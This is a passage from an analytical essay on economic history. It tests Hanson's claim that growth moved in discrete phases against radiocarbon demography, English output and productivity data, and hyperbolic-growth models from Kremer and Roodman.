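*A model of long-term population growth* lists three main biases in radiocarbon data: archaeologists dig some sites more than others, old material decays, and the curve that converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years is not a straight line. A study of Atlantic Iberia, *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, shows how much screening the dates need. It started with 371 dates from 62 sites and ended with 284 after dropping those with errors above 200 years, adjusting dates from human bones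 for seafood in the diet, and keeping one date for each 30-year phase of a site. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) replaces the curve made by summing dates with a statistical model designed to detect directly when the rate of dated samples changed.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested the usual method on simulated foragers whose numbers rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from the simulation and summed them as an archaeologist would. The resulting curve followed the long-run average but missed the cycles entirely. Earlier work had shown that the method can detect events lasting 100 to 200 years. A radiocarbon curve could therefore reveal a transition lasting a millennium or more, but growth rates calculated from short stretches of it are unreliable.

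### Births and deaths among the first farmers

Researchers call the faster population growth that usually followed farming the Neolithic demographic transition. *Human-Plant Coevolution* describes it as the most striking change that came with farming. Much of the evidence comes from studying cemeteries, an approach associated with the French researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead, so cemeteries contain a higher proportion of immature skeletons.

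*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared the largest set of European cemeteries then available with counts of radiocarbon dates. Both showed faster population growth after farming arrived, and the two measures were significantly correlated. Because cemeteries and radiocarbon dates have quite different biases, their agreement is good evidence that the faster growth was real.

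Cemeteries are much weaker evidence that the faster growth lasted. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, point out that death rates cannot be measured from cemeteries. They cite an estimate that women had two more births each during the change to farming. On their figures, forager women needed about 4.11 births each to sustain growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 births would have doubled that rate. With a generation of 27 years, two extra births and no extra deaths would have raised growth to about 1.5% a year. At that rate, a village of 100 would have grown to 300 million people within a thousand years, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births, and fairly soon.

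The boom and bust in the central Mediterranean fits this account, in which births rise after farming arrives, deaths catch up within a few centuries, and the long-run growth rate may end up only slightly higher than before. The dispute is less about whether European farmers multiplied at first than about how much of the gain lasted. Zahid and colleagues took their European figures from work by Stephen Shennan, who was also one of Downey's co-authors.

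### Foragers who doubled every 1,700 years

Zahid and colleagues tested whether farming raised long-run population growth by studying people who did not farm. They collected 7,900 radiocarbon dates left by foragers in Wyoming and Colorado and fitted an exponential curve to the period from about 11,000 to 4000 BC. Population grew by 0.041% a year (standard error 0.003 percentage points), doubling every 1,700 years. The rate was about the same in European societies that were farming or taking it up, in Australia, and in North America as a whole. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise long-run population growth, and that climate or human biology controlled it instead. Bettinger (2016) found the comparison compelling in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary in the same journal.

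If this is the right rate for foragers, Hanson's denominator is too long by a factor of about 130. His first case also loses most of its speed-up, because growth becomes less than twice as fast when the doubling time falls from 1,700 years to 909. Even with Hanson's sharp exponent of 2.4, the formula for the transition ratio then gives about 3, and a change that small would not count as a jump between growth phases.

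The growth rate of 0.041% depends on choices such as the correction for decay and the period fitted. The published correction increases the older counts relative to the newer ones, which lowers the rate over the 7,000 years from roughly 0.053%. The fit stops before the Wyoming and Colorado curve flattens and then falls, after 4000 BC. North America as a whole shows no such fall, so people may have moved away.

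These foragers' numbers grew by 0.041% a year for 7,000 years, a nearly eighteenfold rise. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that forager populations cannot grow for long unless the land produces more food, because they depend on what nature provides. It seems unlikely that Wyoming and Colorado became eighteen times as productive. Another possible explanation is that people had reached the Americas not long before, and a new population can grow for millennia before it fills a continent. That explanation works less well for Australia, where people had lived for tens of thousands of years and radiocarbon dates still indicate growth of 0.04% a year over the last 5,000 years.

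Zahid and colleagues also compared their result with world population estimates that do not use radiocarbon. These estimates give similar growth rates, of 0.03% to 0.05% a year for each continent between about 10,000 BC and the birth of Christ. This agreement does not show that growth was steady, because a sudden step halfway through the period could produce the same average. If world population had not grown at all until 5000 BC and had then grown by 0.072% a year, the average over the ten thousand years would be 0.036%, which is within their range.

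Other estimates do show such a step. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) puts the human population at 4 to 10 million some 15,000 years ago and still at about 4 million by 7,000 years ago, after which it grew by 0.072% a year until about 1450. Had it grown by 0.04% a year over those first 8,000 years, it would have multiplied about 25-fold. The radiocarbon curves and the world totals are thus inconsistent for the period when farming began, and neither source is reliable enough to rule out the other. The growth rate for North America as a whole is 0.05%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, so a doubling of growth could fall within the margin of error.

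### The ratio under different assumptions

The 224,000-year doubling time depends mostly on when the foraging phase began, because it spreads the 8.6 doublings from 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years. If the phase began around 200,000 BC, as Erdil thinks possible, each doubling takes about 22,000 years, though Erdil gives a rounder figure of 10,000. Zahid and colleagues suggest a small African population more than 50,000 years ago. Starting with 10,000 people 50,000 years ago gives a doubling time of about 4,400 years.

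Errors in the starting population matter less. Genetic studies estimate an "effective" population, which is usually smaller than the real one, but tripling the starting number removes only 1.6 of the 8.6 doublings.

The table shows each of five possible lengths of the transition divided by each of four doubling times for foraging. A ratio above 1 means the transition took longer than one doubling time, which contradicts even the loosest version of Hanson's claim.

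| Length of the transition | 224,000 years (phase begins 2 million BC) | 22,000 years (begins 200,000 BC) | 4,400 years (begins 48,000 BC) | 1,700 years (radiocarbon rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 years: surge in the central Mediterranean | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 years: Erdil's estimate | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 2,400 years: Hanson's CES curve | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
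| 3,500 years: domestication of wheat and barley | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| 5,500 years: first cultivation to north-west Europe | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.2 |

The ratio stays below 1 if the foraging phase began before about 31,000 BC, assuming a transition of 2,400 years, or before about 57,000 BC, assuming 5,500 years. Hanson's strict version, which sets the limit at a quarter of a doubling time, requires a start before about 93,000 BC even with the shorter transition. People lived by foraging long before any of these dates, so the claim looks safe if the whole phase belongs in the average, an assumption that the radiocarbon column calls into question.

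### Whether crashes belong in the average

Foragers can multiply quickly. Gurven and Davison found that the hunter-gatherers in their sample grew by an average of 1.1% a year in the twentieth century, which doubles a population in 63 years. Tax records used by Tallavaara and Jørgensen show that Sámi communities in northern Scandinavia grew by 1% to 3% a year between crashes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. One crash followed a war between Sweden and Russia. Another, around 1650, came after rapid growth and complaints that game was scarce.

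No population keeps up such rates for long. Gurven and Davison tested several explanations for the mismatch between fast growth today and almost none over prehistory, which they call the forager population paradox. Disasters alone would have had to be implausibly frequent to explain it. For the Ache of Paraguay, even disasters that multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have had to strike every seven years to stop growth. But if women in an average forager group had five births each instead of six and death rates were 20% higher, one such disaster every 120 years would hold the population steady. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of the first settlement of Australia and New Guinea, also includes a 14% chance in each generation of a local catastrophe that kills about half the people.

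This supports Hanson's use of a long average. The transition ratio compares how long a shift took with how long the old economy took to double, and a population that grew for eighty years and then collapsed had not doubled in any lasting sense. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* notes that early farmers also had spells of rapid growth followed by reductions. The farming rate includes these crashes, so removing them from only the foraging rate would be inconsistent.

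But this reply does not refute Zahid and colleagues. Their 0.041% figure is also a long-run average, taken over 7,000 years, and it includes booms and busts lasting from a few centuries to a thousand years. It leaves out everything before the ice age ended, so the disagreement is about which millennia to average over.

Zahid's rate cannot have applied to much of the foraging phase. At 0.04% a year, 10,000 people become 4 million in about 15,000 years. For the remaining 99% of Hanson's two million years, the population must have barely grown, or ice ages and other disasters must have repeatedly reversed its growth. The researchers similarly calculate that running the rate backwards from the world population of 1800 leaves only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago.

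Hanson's average has the opposite weakness, because it runs across the evolution of modern humans and so mixes changes in the species with changes in how it lived. The 22,000-year column seems the fairest compromise, because it covers roughly the time that anatomically modern people have existed and still includes their crashes. It gives a ratio of 0.11 for a 2,400-year transition and 0.25 for a 5,500-year one. The shift to farming still passes the loose test easily, but the ratio of 0.01 from Hanson's curve is probably too small by a factor of ten or more.

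The cause of the shift is less certain than the ratio. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016), Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel of the University of Utah used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to show that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled around 4900 BC and kept growing quickly until about 3200 BC. People domesticated plants there only around 3000 BC, so the growth came first. Some genetic studies that Zahid and colleagues cite also find that human populations began to expand before farming. If growth rose from almost nothing to 0.04% a year as the climate warmed, the largest jump in the prehistoric record happened among foragers, and farming later perhaps doubled the rate.

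## The Industrial Revolution

The shift to industry left far better records than the shift to farming. Historians have series for wages, rents and population, and annual estimates of English output since 1270. But English growth sped up long before the first factories, so testing Hanson's claim requires deciding whether those earlier centuries belong to the old economy or to the transition.

### World growth since 1500

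The growth rates below come from De Long's 1998 figures, except for the last row, which uses Roodman's. The second and third columns, but not the last, include De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year when spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth without the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.27% | 255 years | 0.27% |
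| 1600–1700 | 0.26% | 267 years | 0.26% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 123 years | 0.56% |
| 1800–1850 | 1.4% | 48 years | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.2% | 31 years | 1.5% |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6% | 26 years | 1.9% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.6% | 15 years | 3.9% |
| 2000–2019 | 4.4% | 16 years | 3.7% |

Several start dates are defensible. One reason to start in 1500 is that growth in the sixteenth century was already more than three times the farming average of 0.08%. The growth rate doubled after 1700. Another popular date is 1820, because income per person began to grow much faster around then in the countries that industrialised first. In Western Europe and the United States, it grew by 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820 and by 1.24% a year from 1820 to 1900 (Jones 2016, *The Facts of Economic Growth*).

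The end date is also debatable. Open Philanthropy describes growth as roughly constant since about 1900. That describes income per person in the United States fairly well, but world product grew much faster after 1950 than in the half-century before. The next table divides each possible length by Hanson's farming doubling time of 909 years.

| Start | Ending in 1900 | Ending in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
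| 1500 | 400 years, ratio 0.44 | 450 years, ratio 0.50 |
| 1700 | 200 years, ratio 0.22 | 250 years, ratio 0.28 |
| 1820 | 80 years, ratio 0.09 | 130 years, ratio 0.14 |

Every ratio is below 1, so the loose version of the claim holds for all of these dates. The strict version, a quarter of a doubling time, holds for about half of them. Starting in 1820 makes the transition look too short, because growth in the previous century was already seven times the farming rate. The best-supported start and end dates are 1700 and 1950, close to the 1715 and 1970 given by Hanson's curve when it ends at a 15-year doubling time. Both pairs give a ratio of 0.28, as expected, since both use De Long's data.

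The divisor is a bigger problem than the dates. By 1500–1700, world product was doubling about every 260 years instead of every 909. Dividing the 250-year transition by 260 gives 0.96, so the shift to industry took about as long as one doubling at the 1500–1700 rate. Whether 260 years is a fair divisor depends on what was driving growth before 1700, and the English records are the best evidence on that.

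### How historians came to see the change as gradual

In the traditional account, growth began with the Industrial Revolution in the late eighteenth century. Walther Hoffmann's index of British industry, published in 1955, showed growth speeding up in 1770, the year James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole measured the whole economy and found a dramatic acceleration too.

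In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution. Rondo Cameron, another historian, wrote in 1982 that the Industrial Revolution "scarcely deserves the epithet 'revolutionary'". If Britain reached its nineteenth-century level of output by growing more slowly than historians had thought, it must have started from a higher level. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) explains that this implies output per person was already fairly high by the middle of the eighteenth century, so substantial growth had happened earlier.

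Broadberry, Campbell, Klein and colleagues (2015) then rebuilt the national accounts back to the thirteenth century in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*. They estimated the annual output of farms, industry and services and added them up. Output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. An earlier paper from the same project, *British economic growth*, puts average growth in output per person at 0.20% a year for England up to 1700 and 0.48% for Britain from 1700 to 1870. The second rate is close to Crafts and Harley's, and *British economic growth and the business cycle, 1700–1850* also finds its long-run growth rates consistent with theirs.

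Growth averaged 0.20%, but most of the rise before 1700 came in two bursts. The first followed the Black Death of 1348, which left fewer people to share the same land. The second came in the later seventeenth century.

Gregory Clark disagrees about the level of income. Working from wages, rents and other incomes instead of output, he estimates that incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. But he also finds slow growth in income per person from about 1600, so the dispute is mostly about the Middle Ages.

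### English growth since 1300

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted trend lines to these annual estimates, allowing the growth rate to change at a few dates. Their data cover England to 1700, Great Britain to 1870 and the United Kingdom to 1913. Total output did not grow before the Black Death, which cut it by 27%. Output then shrank by 0.15% a year until 1476.

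The table shows the trends after that. The growth rates for total output and output per person come from separate fits with different break dates, so the last column, which subtracts the second rate from the first, is only a rough guide to population growth.

| Period | Total output | Output per person | Implied population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1477–1663 | 0.60% a year | 0.03% a year | 0.57% a year |
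| 1664–1707 | 0.60% | 0.84% | −0.24% |
| 1708–1781 | 0.60% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 1782–1822 | 2.04% | 0.27% | 1.77% |
| 1823–1913 | 2.04% | 1.03% | 1.01% |

The two series show growth changing at different times. Output per person barely moved until 1663 and then grew quickly for four decades. Total output, which is Hanson's measure, grew at a constant 0.60% a year for three centuries, with no change in the 1660s. The two differ because of population. Before 1663, the extra output fed more people. For a few decades afterwards the population stopped growing, so the same rise in output made each person richer.

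The margin of error on the 0.60% is small, from 0.56% to 0.64%, but it was calculated with the break dates fixed. Crafts and Mills chose those dates by eye, guided by Broadberry and colleagues' narrative, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. Using a smoothing method that needs no break dates, they also estimated that growth in total output peaked at 2.4% a year in 1851. The standard errors were about 0.8 percentage points, so differences in growth between periods are not statistically significant at the usual level. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar allowed two breaks in output per person and found them in 1582 and 1853.

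### When productivity began to grow

Total output can grow simply because there are more people. To find out when the English economy became more productive, Bouscasse and colleagues used wages and population instead of output estimates. They consider wages and population among the best-measured series over such a long period.

Their method relies on the fixed supply of land. If more people work the same fields with the same techniques, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. If plague kills half of them, wages rise. As long as techniques do not improve, wages and population move along a single downward-sloping curve. In logarithms, the simplest form of the model is

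w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l is the amount of labour, a is productivity, φ is a constant, and α sets how steeply wages fall as labour grows. The Black Death provides an estimate of α, because it changed the population suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the economy. With α known, the wage and population data give a for every decade.

England moved up and then back down the curve relating wages to population. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. By 1600, the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. After that, wages and population rose together, which means the curve must have shifted.

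In the published version, productivity growth is zero before 1600, then 2% a decade until 1800 (95% interval 1% to 4%) and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (3% to 8%). The date of the first break was estimated, and could have fallen anywhere between 1550 and 1800, but the second break, in 1810, was fixed in advance. The paper is therefore good evidence for an early start but doesn't help date the later acceleration. Other work supports the start date, since the share of English workers in agriculture also began a long fall around 1600.

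The growth rates are less certain than the start date of 1600, which did not change between drafts. In the 2021 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth at 4% a decade for 1600–1810. In a 2023 draft, they estimated 3% a decade for 1600–1760 and 6% from 1770.

The 5% figure also depends on how one treats coal. Before steam power, most energy came from the land, as food for workers, feed for animals and firewood. Coal removed the limit that land placed on energy. The model therefore lets land's weight in production fall after 1760, from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. If that weight is held constant, productivity growth after 1810 is 16% a decade instead of 5%. The transition ratio is the same whether the escape from land counts as productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy, because output grew either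 way.

Coal also comes closest, in the English record, to Hanson's picture of a new economy growing inside an old one. It supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850, according to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Coal use grew by an average of 1.8% a year before 1700 and 2.0% a year from 1700 to 1850. Within the later period, average growth rose from 1.0% a year between 1700 and 1750 to 2.8% a year between 1800 and 1850.

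### Christiano and Erdil on England

Ege Erdil saw the Industrial Revolution as a new kind of economy that began in Britain and the Netherlands and spread from there. In an online discussion of Erdil's essay on growth phases, Paul Christiano objected that if a fast-growing economy had simply spread outwards, it should have been growing fast at its source. Hanson's model gives the industrial phase a growth rate of about 12% a year, but Britain was growing at less than 1% when the phase supposedly began there.

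Erdil answered that industrial economies usually grow at about 3% a year, and that countries that grew much faster were catching up. Christiano replied that the spread of industry from country to country could not explain why growth had risen so slowly in the United Kingdom, where industry started. He thought British growth had not reached 3% until the twentieth century.

He then cited Crafts and Mills' growth figures of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% afterwards. At the first rate, a still mainly agricultural economy doubled roughly every century, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years to double. He asked whether the phase transition had already happened by 1476.

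Erdil was sure it had not. He put the start in the first half of the seventeenth century, around the English Civil War, and the end at roughly the close of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. A clear break in British output per person in the middle of the seventeenth century had helped convince him that the change was sharp. But when he looked again, he noticed that total output showed no such break, and he suggested that the Civil War might have disturbed an otherwise smooth trend. He accepted that the graphs of English data counted against separate phases and in favour of a smoother model, such as hyperbolic growth, and he wrote that the picture was "less clear than I'd previously thought".

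Erdil was right that total output shows no seventeenth-century break, and the population figures explain why without any appeal to the Civil War. But he may have conceded a little too much about the date. The productivity estimates, which are based on wages and population instead of output, put a real change at about 1600, close to his original date. They do not support a sudden change. At 2% a decade, productivity takes 350 years to double and rises by about 10% in the first half-century.

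He still believed in an industrial transition, but a gradual one. He thought much of the gradualness in the world figures came from the spread between countries.

### The ratio for England

The figures in the exchange imply that the transition took longer than one doubling of output. At 0.6% growth a year, output doubles in about 115 years. Erdil's transition lasted about 165 years if it began in 1650 and 200 if it began in 1615, which gives a transition ratio of 1.4 to 1.7. Even the loosest version of Hanson's claim therefore fails in the country where industry began.

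One reply is that growth of 0.6% was already part of the transition. The period used for the divisor, 1477–1781, is supposed to precede the transition but overlaps with most of it. A measure of the old economy's growth rate should use a period that ends before the transition starts.

Output levels give some support to this reply. Multiplying the figures Crafts and Mills quote for output per person and population gives total output, in 1700 prices, of about £28.6 million in the early fourteenth century, £25.8 million in the 1550s and £65.9 million in 1700. So England in the 1550s was still producing about 10% less than before the Black Death. Much of the growth after 1476 was recovery, which could happen without new techniques because a depleted population was refilling land that earlier generations had farmed.

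Christiano anticipated this and argued that growth was fast well before 1781 even if one ignores the plague and measures from peak to peak. From the early fourteenth century to 1700, output grew by 0.21% a year, doubling in about 330 years. That is nearly three times the world average for the farming era, which partly supports his argument, but it is only about a third of the 0.6% he started from. All of the net gain came after the 1550s. If the transition started around 1600, it followed three centuries of little or no net growth, so the old economy would have no measurable doubling time and the ratio would be close to zero.

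The table divides several possible lengths of the English transition by three doubling times: 115 years (from the 1477–1781 trend), 330 years (from peak to peak), and 909 years (from Hanson's world average for farming).

| Dates of the transition | Length | Divided by 115 | Divided by 330 | Divided by 909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1582–1853: breaks found by Greasley and others | 271 years | 2.4 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
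| 1600–1810: breaks in productivity growth | 210 years | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 1650–1815: Erdil | 165 years | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1663–1822: breaks in output per person | 159 years | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 1781–1857: break in total output to its peak growth | 76 years | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The bottom row is the only one where the old trend ends as the transition begins, so its 115-year divisor involves no overlap between the two. Its ratio of 0.66 passes the loose test but fails the strict one. The ratio is this high mainly because growth rose only about 3.4-fold, from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, compared with about sixtyfold for the world.

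The last column combines English dates with a world doubling time. People do the same whenever they date the Industrial Revolution from the Stuarts to the steam engine and compare it with a thousand years of slow growth under farming. This makes the shift look more sudden than it does in either the world figures or the English figures alone.

The choice between the other two columns depends on what sort of growth England had between 1477 and 1650. Earlier farming societies had long booms too, including ancient Rome, Song China and the Islamic world in its golden age. Bouscasse and colleagues find that England's population responded only weakly to income, so modest productivity growth could keep wages high for centuries before population growth reversed the gain. On that reading, if the English boom had faded in 1700, it would be another such episode, and the farming average would include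 both the boom and the slump that followed. The same reasoning justifies counting crashes in the foraging average, and it favours a long average over the 115-year figure.

However, if every spell of faster growth before the factories counts as either recovery or the beginning of the transition under this reply, then the old economy is slow by definition, and no evidence from England could push the ratio above 1. A defender of the claim has to fix a start date and keep to it. Moving the start back to 1477 excludes all the 0.6% growth from the divisor and makes the transition 380 years long with the same 1857 end date, or 0.42 of Hanson's farming doubling time.

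The end date is also less certain than it appears in the table. Christiano pointed out that British output per person was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew by 0.8% a year in the nineteenth century and 1.6% in the twentieth. Measured by income per person, Britain's transition continued long after 1815.

### Why the world changed more smoothly than its parts

World growth is an average of all economies' growth rates, weighted by size. Suppose every country switched overnight from growing at 0.1% a year to growing at 3%, but at different dates between 1800 and 1950. World growth would then rise gradually over 150 years, even though each country's transition was immediate. With an old doubling time of about 690 years, the ratio of transition length to old doubling time would be 0 for each country and 0.22 for the world.

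Because countries industrialized at different times, the first could also grow quickly for decades without much effect on total world output. Great Britain had 6.2 million people in 1700, around 1% of the world's population. Even if it produced 2% of the world's output, raising its growth from 0.6% to 2% a year would have added only 0.03 percentage points to world growth.

For the same reason, British industry cannot explain why world growth rose from 0.26% to 0.56% a year between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Most of that rise came from population growth elsewhere. One likely cause is the spread of potatoes and maize to Europe, Africa and Asia after 1492, a one-time change unrelated to factories. If so, part of the early rise in the world curve was not part of the shift to industry, and it would be more accurate to date the start of that shift to around 1800 than to 1700. This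 would shorten the transition to 150 years and lower the ratio to 0.17. But the long-distance trade that carried the crops also helped England's towns and industries grow, so separating the two causes completely would be artificial.

Countries that industrialised later could copy machines and methods that the pioneers had taken decades to work out, so they often grew faster than Britain ever had. British growth peaked at 2.3–2.4% a year in the 1850s. World product grew faster still after 1950, when many large economies were catching up at once and population was growing quickly. According to Roodman, catch-up growth fades as a country approaches the leaders, as it did in Japan. In the United States, by contrast, output per person has grown fairly steadily since 1870, at about 2% a year on Jones's figures.

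Catch-up growth makes the world's change steeper in the middle of the twentieth century, but it also affects when the transition appears to end. The growth rate that marks the end is partly temporary, and the world reached it about eighty years after the leading economy had settled into steady growth. Erdil attributes the late midpoint of Hanson's fitted curve, 2020, to this staggered spread. In his view, the formula has a single old economy and a single new one, but is being used to describe a series of transitions, first in Britain, then in the rest of Europe, then in Japan and the countries that followed.

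The Industrial Revolution's spread between countries therefore lengthens the transition in the world figures, while the divisor, a doubling time of 909 years, stays long because it averages over all the farming societies that were not booming at the time. Within a single country, the transition can be shorter and its ratio still higher, because a pioneer is likely to have been growing unusually fast beforehand, which makes the divisor smaller. Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States fall between the two cases. Adding his growth rates for population and output per person gives total growth of 0.29% a year from 1000 to 1500, a doubling time of 240 years. But the region's total output had fallen between the years 1 and 1000, so its average growth from 1 to 1500 gives a doubling time of about 830 years. A transition from 1500 to 1900 therefore has a ratio of 1.7 if the old economy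 is measured from 1000, or 0.5 if it is measured from the year 1.

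## Separate steps or continuous acceleration

The transition ratio makes sense only if growth held roughly steady at one rate, changed, and then settled at another. English output was already doubling about once a century before there were any factories, which led Erdil to concede that a smoother curve might fit better. On this view, growth has been speeding up since the start of farming or earlier, the two revolutions are parts of a single curve, and people imposed the divisions between phases.

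### More people, more ideas, more output

The accelerating curve has a short equation:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world product, s is a constant, and B controls how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows at the same rate forever. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic, which means the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of population figures and got a "doomsday" of Friday, 13 November 2026. Fertility began to fall around the world soon after they made this calculation.

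The economist Michael Kremer gave the equation a mechanism in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea in a given year, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Unlike land or tools, a better plough design can be used by every farmer at once, so the whole population benefits from every idea. Output rises, and in a Malthusian economy the extra output soon leads to a larger population, which produces ideas faster still. In the simplest version, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so B is 1.

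The value of B depends on whether old ideas help people find new ones. Kremer's more general formula allows for this. If old ideas don't help at all, according to a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, growth still accelerates, but more slowly, rising only with population to the power of two thirds.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. He regressed the growth rate between successive dates on the population at the start of each interval. For data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots De Long's output figures without the allowance for new goods and finds a similar pattern, with growth rising roughly in line with the size of the economy.

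Hanson (2000) drew separate phases from nearly the same numbers. If growth rises a hundredfold whenever output rises three hundredfold, roughly as in his summary, a line through the middle of the steps has a B of about 0.8. The stepwise and continuous accounts therefore have about the same average slope. They differ on whether growth rose in steps or smoothly, and the data have few points where the two accounts would differ most.

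### How fast a hyperbola speeds up

B determines how fast a transition happens on the smooth curve. The arithmetic below comes from the equation, not from Kremer's or Roodman's papers.

Write g for the growth rate. When output rises by 1%, g rises by about B%, so g itself grows at the rate B × g:

dg/dt = B × g²

It follows that 1/g falls by B every year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, so it falls in a straight line too, by 0.69 years per year if B is 1 and by 0.38 if B is 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate. For growth to rise k-fold, 1/g has to shrink to 1/(kg), and this takes

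length = (1 − 1/k) / (B × g)

Dividing by the doubling time at the start gives

transition ratio = (1 − 1/k) / (B ln 2)

For a sixtyfold rise, the ratio is 1.4 if B is 1 and 2.6 if B is 0.55. A larger rise barely increases the ratio, because growth becomes infinite within 1.44 or 2.62 starting doubling times, respectively. But with Hanson's curves, a larger rise lowers the ratio. A reliably measured ratio well below 1 would therefore count against hyperbolic growth.

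The difficulty is that this formula divides by the doubling time at the moment the clock starts, while Hanson divides by an average for the whole earlier phase. On an accelerating curve, that average includes millennia when growth was much slower. Suppose someone split a smooth hyperbola at some point and treated the seven doublings before it as a phase, about as many as in the farming era. The table shows the ratio they would find for a sixtyfold rise after that point.

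| What the length is divided by | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time when the clock starts | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Time taken by the last completed doubling | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Average time per doubling over the last seven | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The best-supported ratio for the shift to industry, 0.28, uses a long average as its divisor. A smooth curve with B at about two thirds would produce the same figure without any phases. So the ratio as Hanson and Erdil calculate it cannot show whether the shift to industry was a separate step or part of a continuous acceleration, no matter how carefully historians date the transition.

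Dividing by the growth rate just before the change is a fairer test. Using the 1500–1700 rate gives a ratio of 0.96 for industry. That is a faster change than the smooth curve allows at either value of B, but the gap between 0.96 and 1.4 isn't large given that researchers chose the dates by judgement.

The shift to farming is harder to fit to a smooth curve, at least on Hanson's figures. On a hyperbola, growth rises only as the economy gets bigger. For growth to rise a hundredfold, the economy must become a hundred times larger if B is 1, and more than four thousand times larger if B is 0.55. On Hanson's fitted curve, growth rose more than a hundredfold as it went from twice its old rate to near its new one, while output rose only 2.6-fold. That looks like a real step. But if foragers were already multiplying at the radiocarbon rate of 0.041% a year, there was hardly any step.

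### Roodman's model

Roodman did the most careful statistical analysis of the accelerating curve, using data that end in 2019. His paper is dated June 2020, and he posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

Roodman built his own series for world product. Like Hanson, he took populations after 10,000 BC from the 1978 atlas, but he rejected both of De Long's adjustments to income. First, De Long had inferred early incomes from population growth, relying on a relationship he observed in an age when people were escaping from subsistence. This method also did poorly against Maddison's later estimates, in which world income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, whereas De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494. Second, Roodman rejected the fourfold allowance for new goods after 1800, arguing that goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

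Roodman's model extends the basic equation with a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the decay of knowledge, and with random shocks whose effects carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows later growth, and a lucky invention speeds it up. Kremer's regression gave each observation a separate error and did not follow that error's later effects. Roodman compared the methods on simulated histories with a known B. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. He expected his method to do better because his own model had generated the histories, but the exercise shows how much the choice of method can affect precision.

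The preferred fit uses 36 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gives the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. Its estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting the series a million years ago, or using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, gives estimates from 0.43 to 0.63. Errors in the ancient figures have little effect. When Roodman multiplied the oldest by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, B rose to 0.62. Dividing instead of multiplying lowered it to 0.49. For B between 0.43 and 0.63, the upper limit on how long an acceleration of any size can take is between 3.4 and 2.3 times the doubling time at its start.

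A formal test on the million-year series decisively rejects exponential growth. Garfinkel points out that the rejected model has a single growth rate for all of history, which neither side believes. The test therefore shows that the growth rate rose, but not whether it rose smoothly or in steps.

The preferred fit also has little bearing on the first transition, because it begins at 10,000 BC and leaves out the foraging phase. Roodman started there because people may have accumulated knowledge quite differently before they had language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago. When he fit the whole million years, an economy starting at the beginning had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off in the model. He suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model is missing something, and he doubts that the same parameters should hold before and after language. A change in parameters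 with language would also be a kind of step, although it would come well before farming.

### Why runs of errors matter

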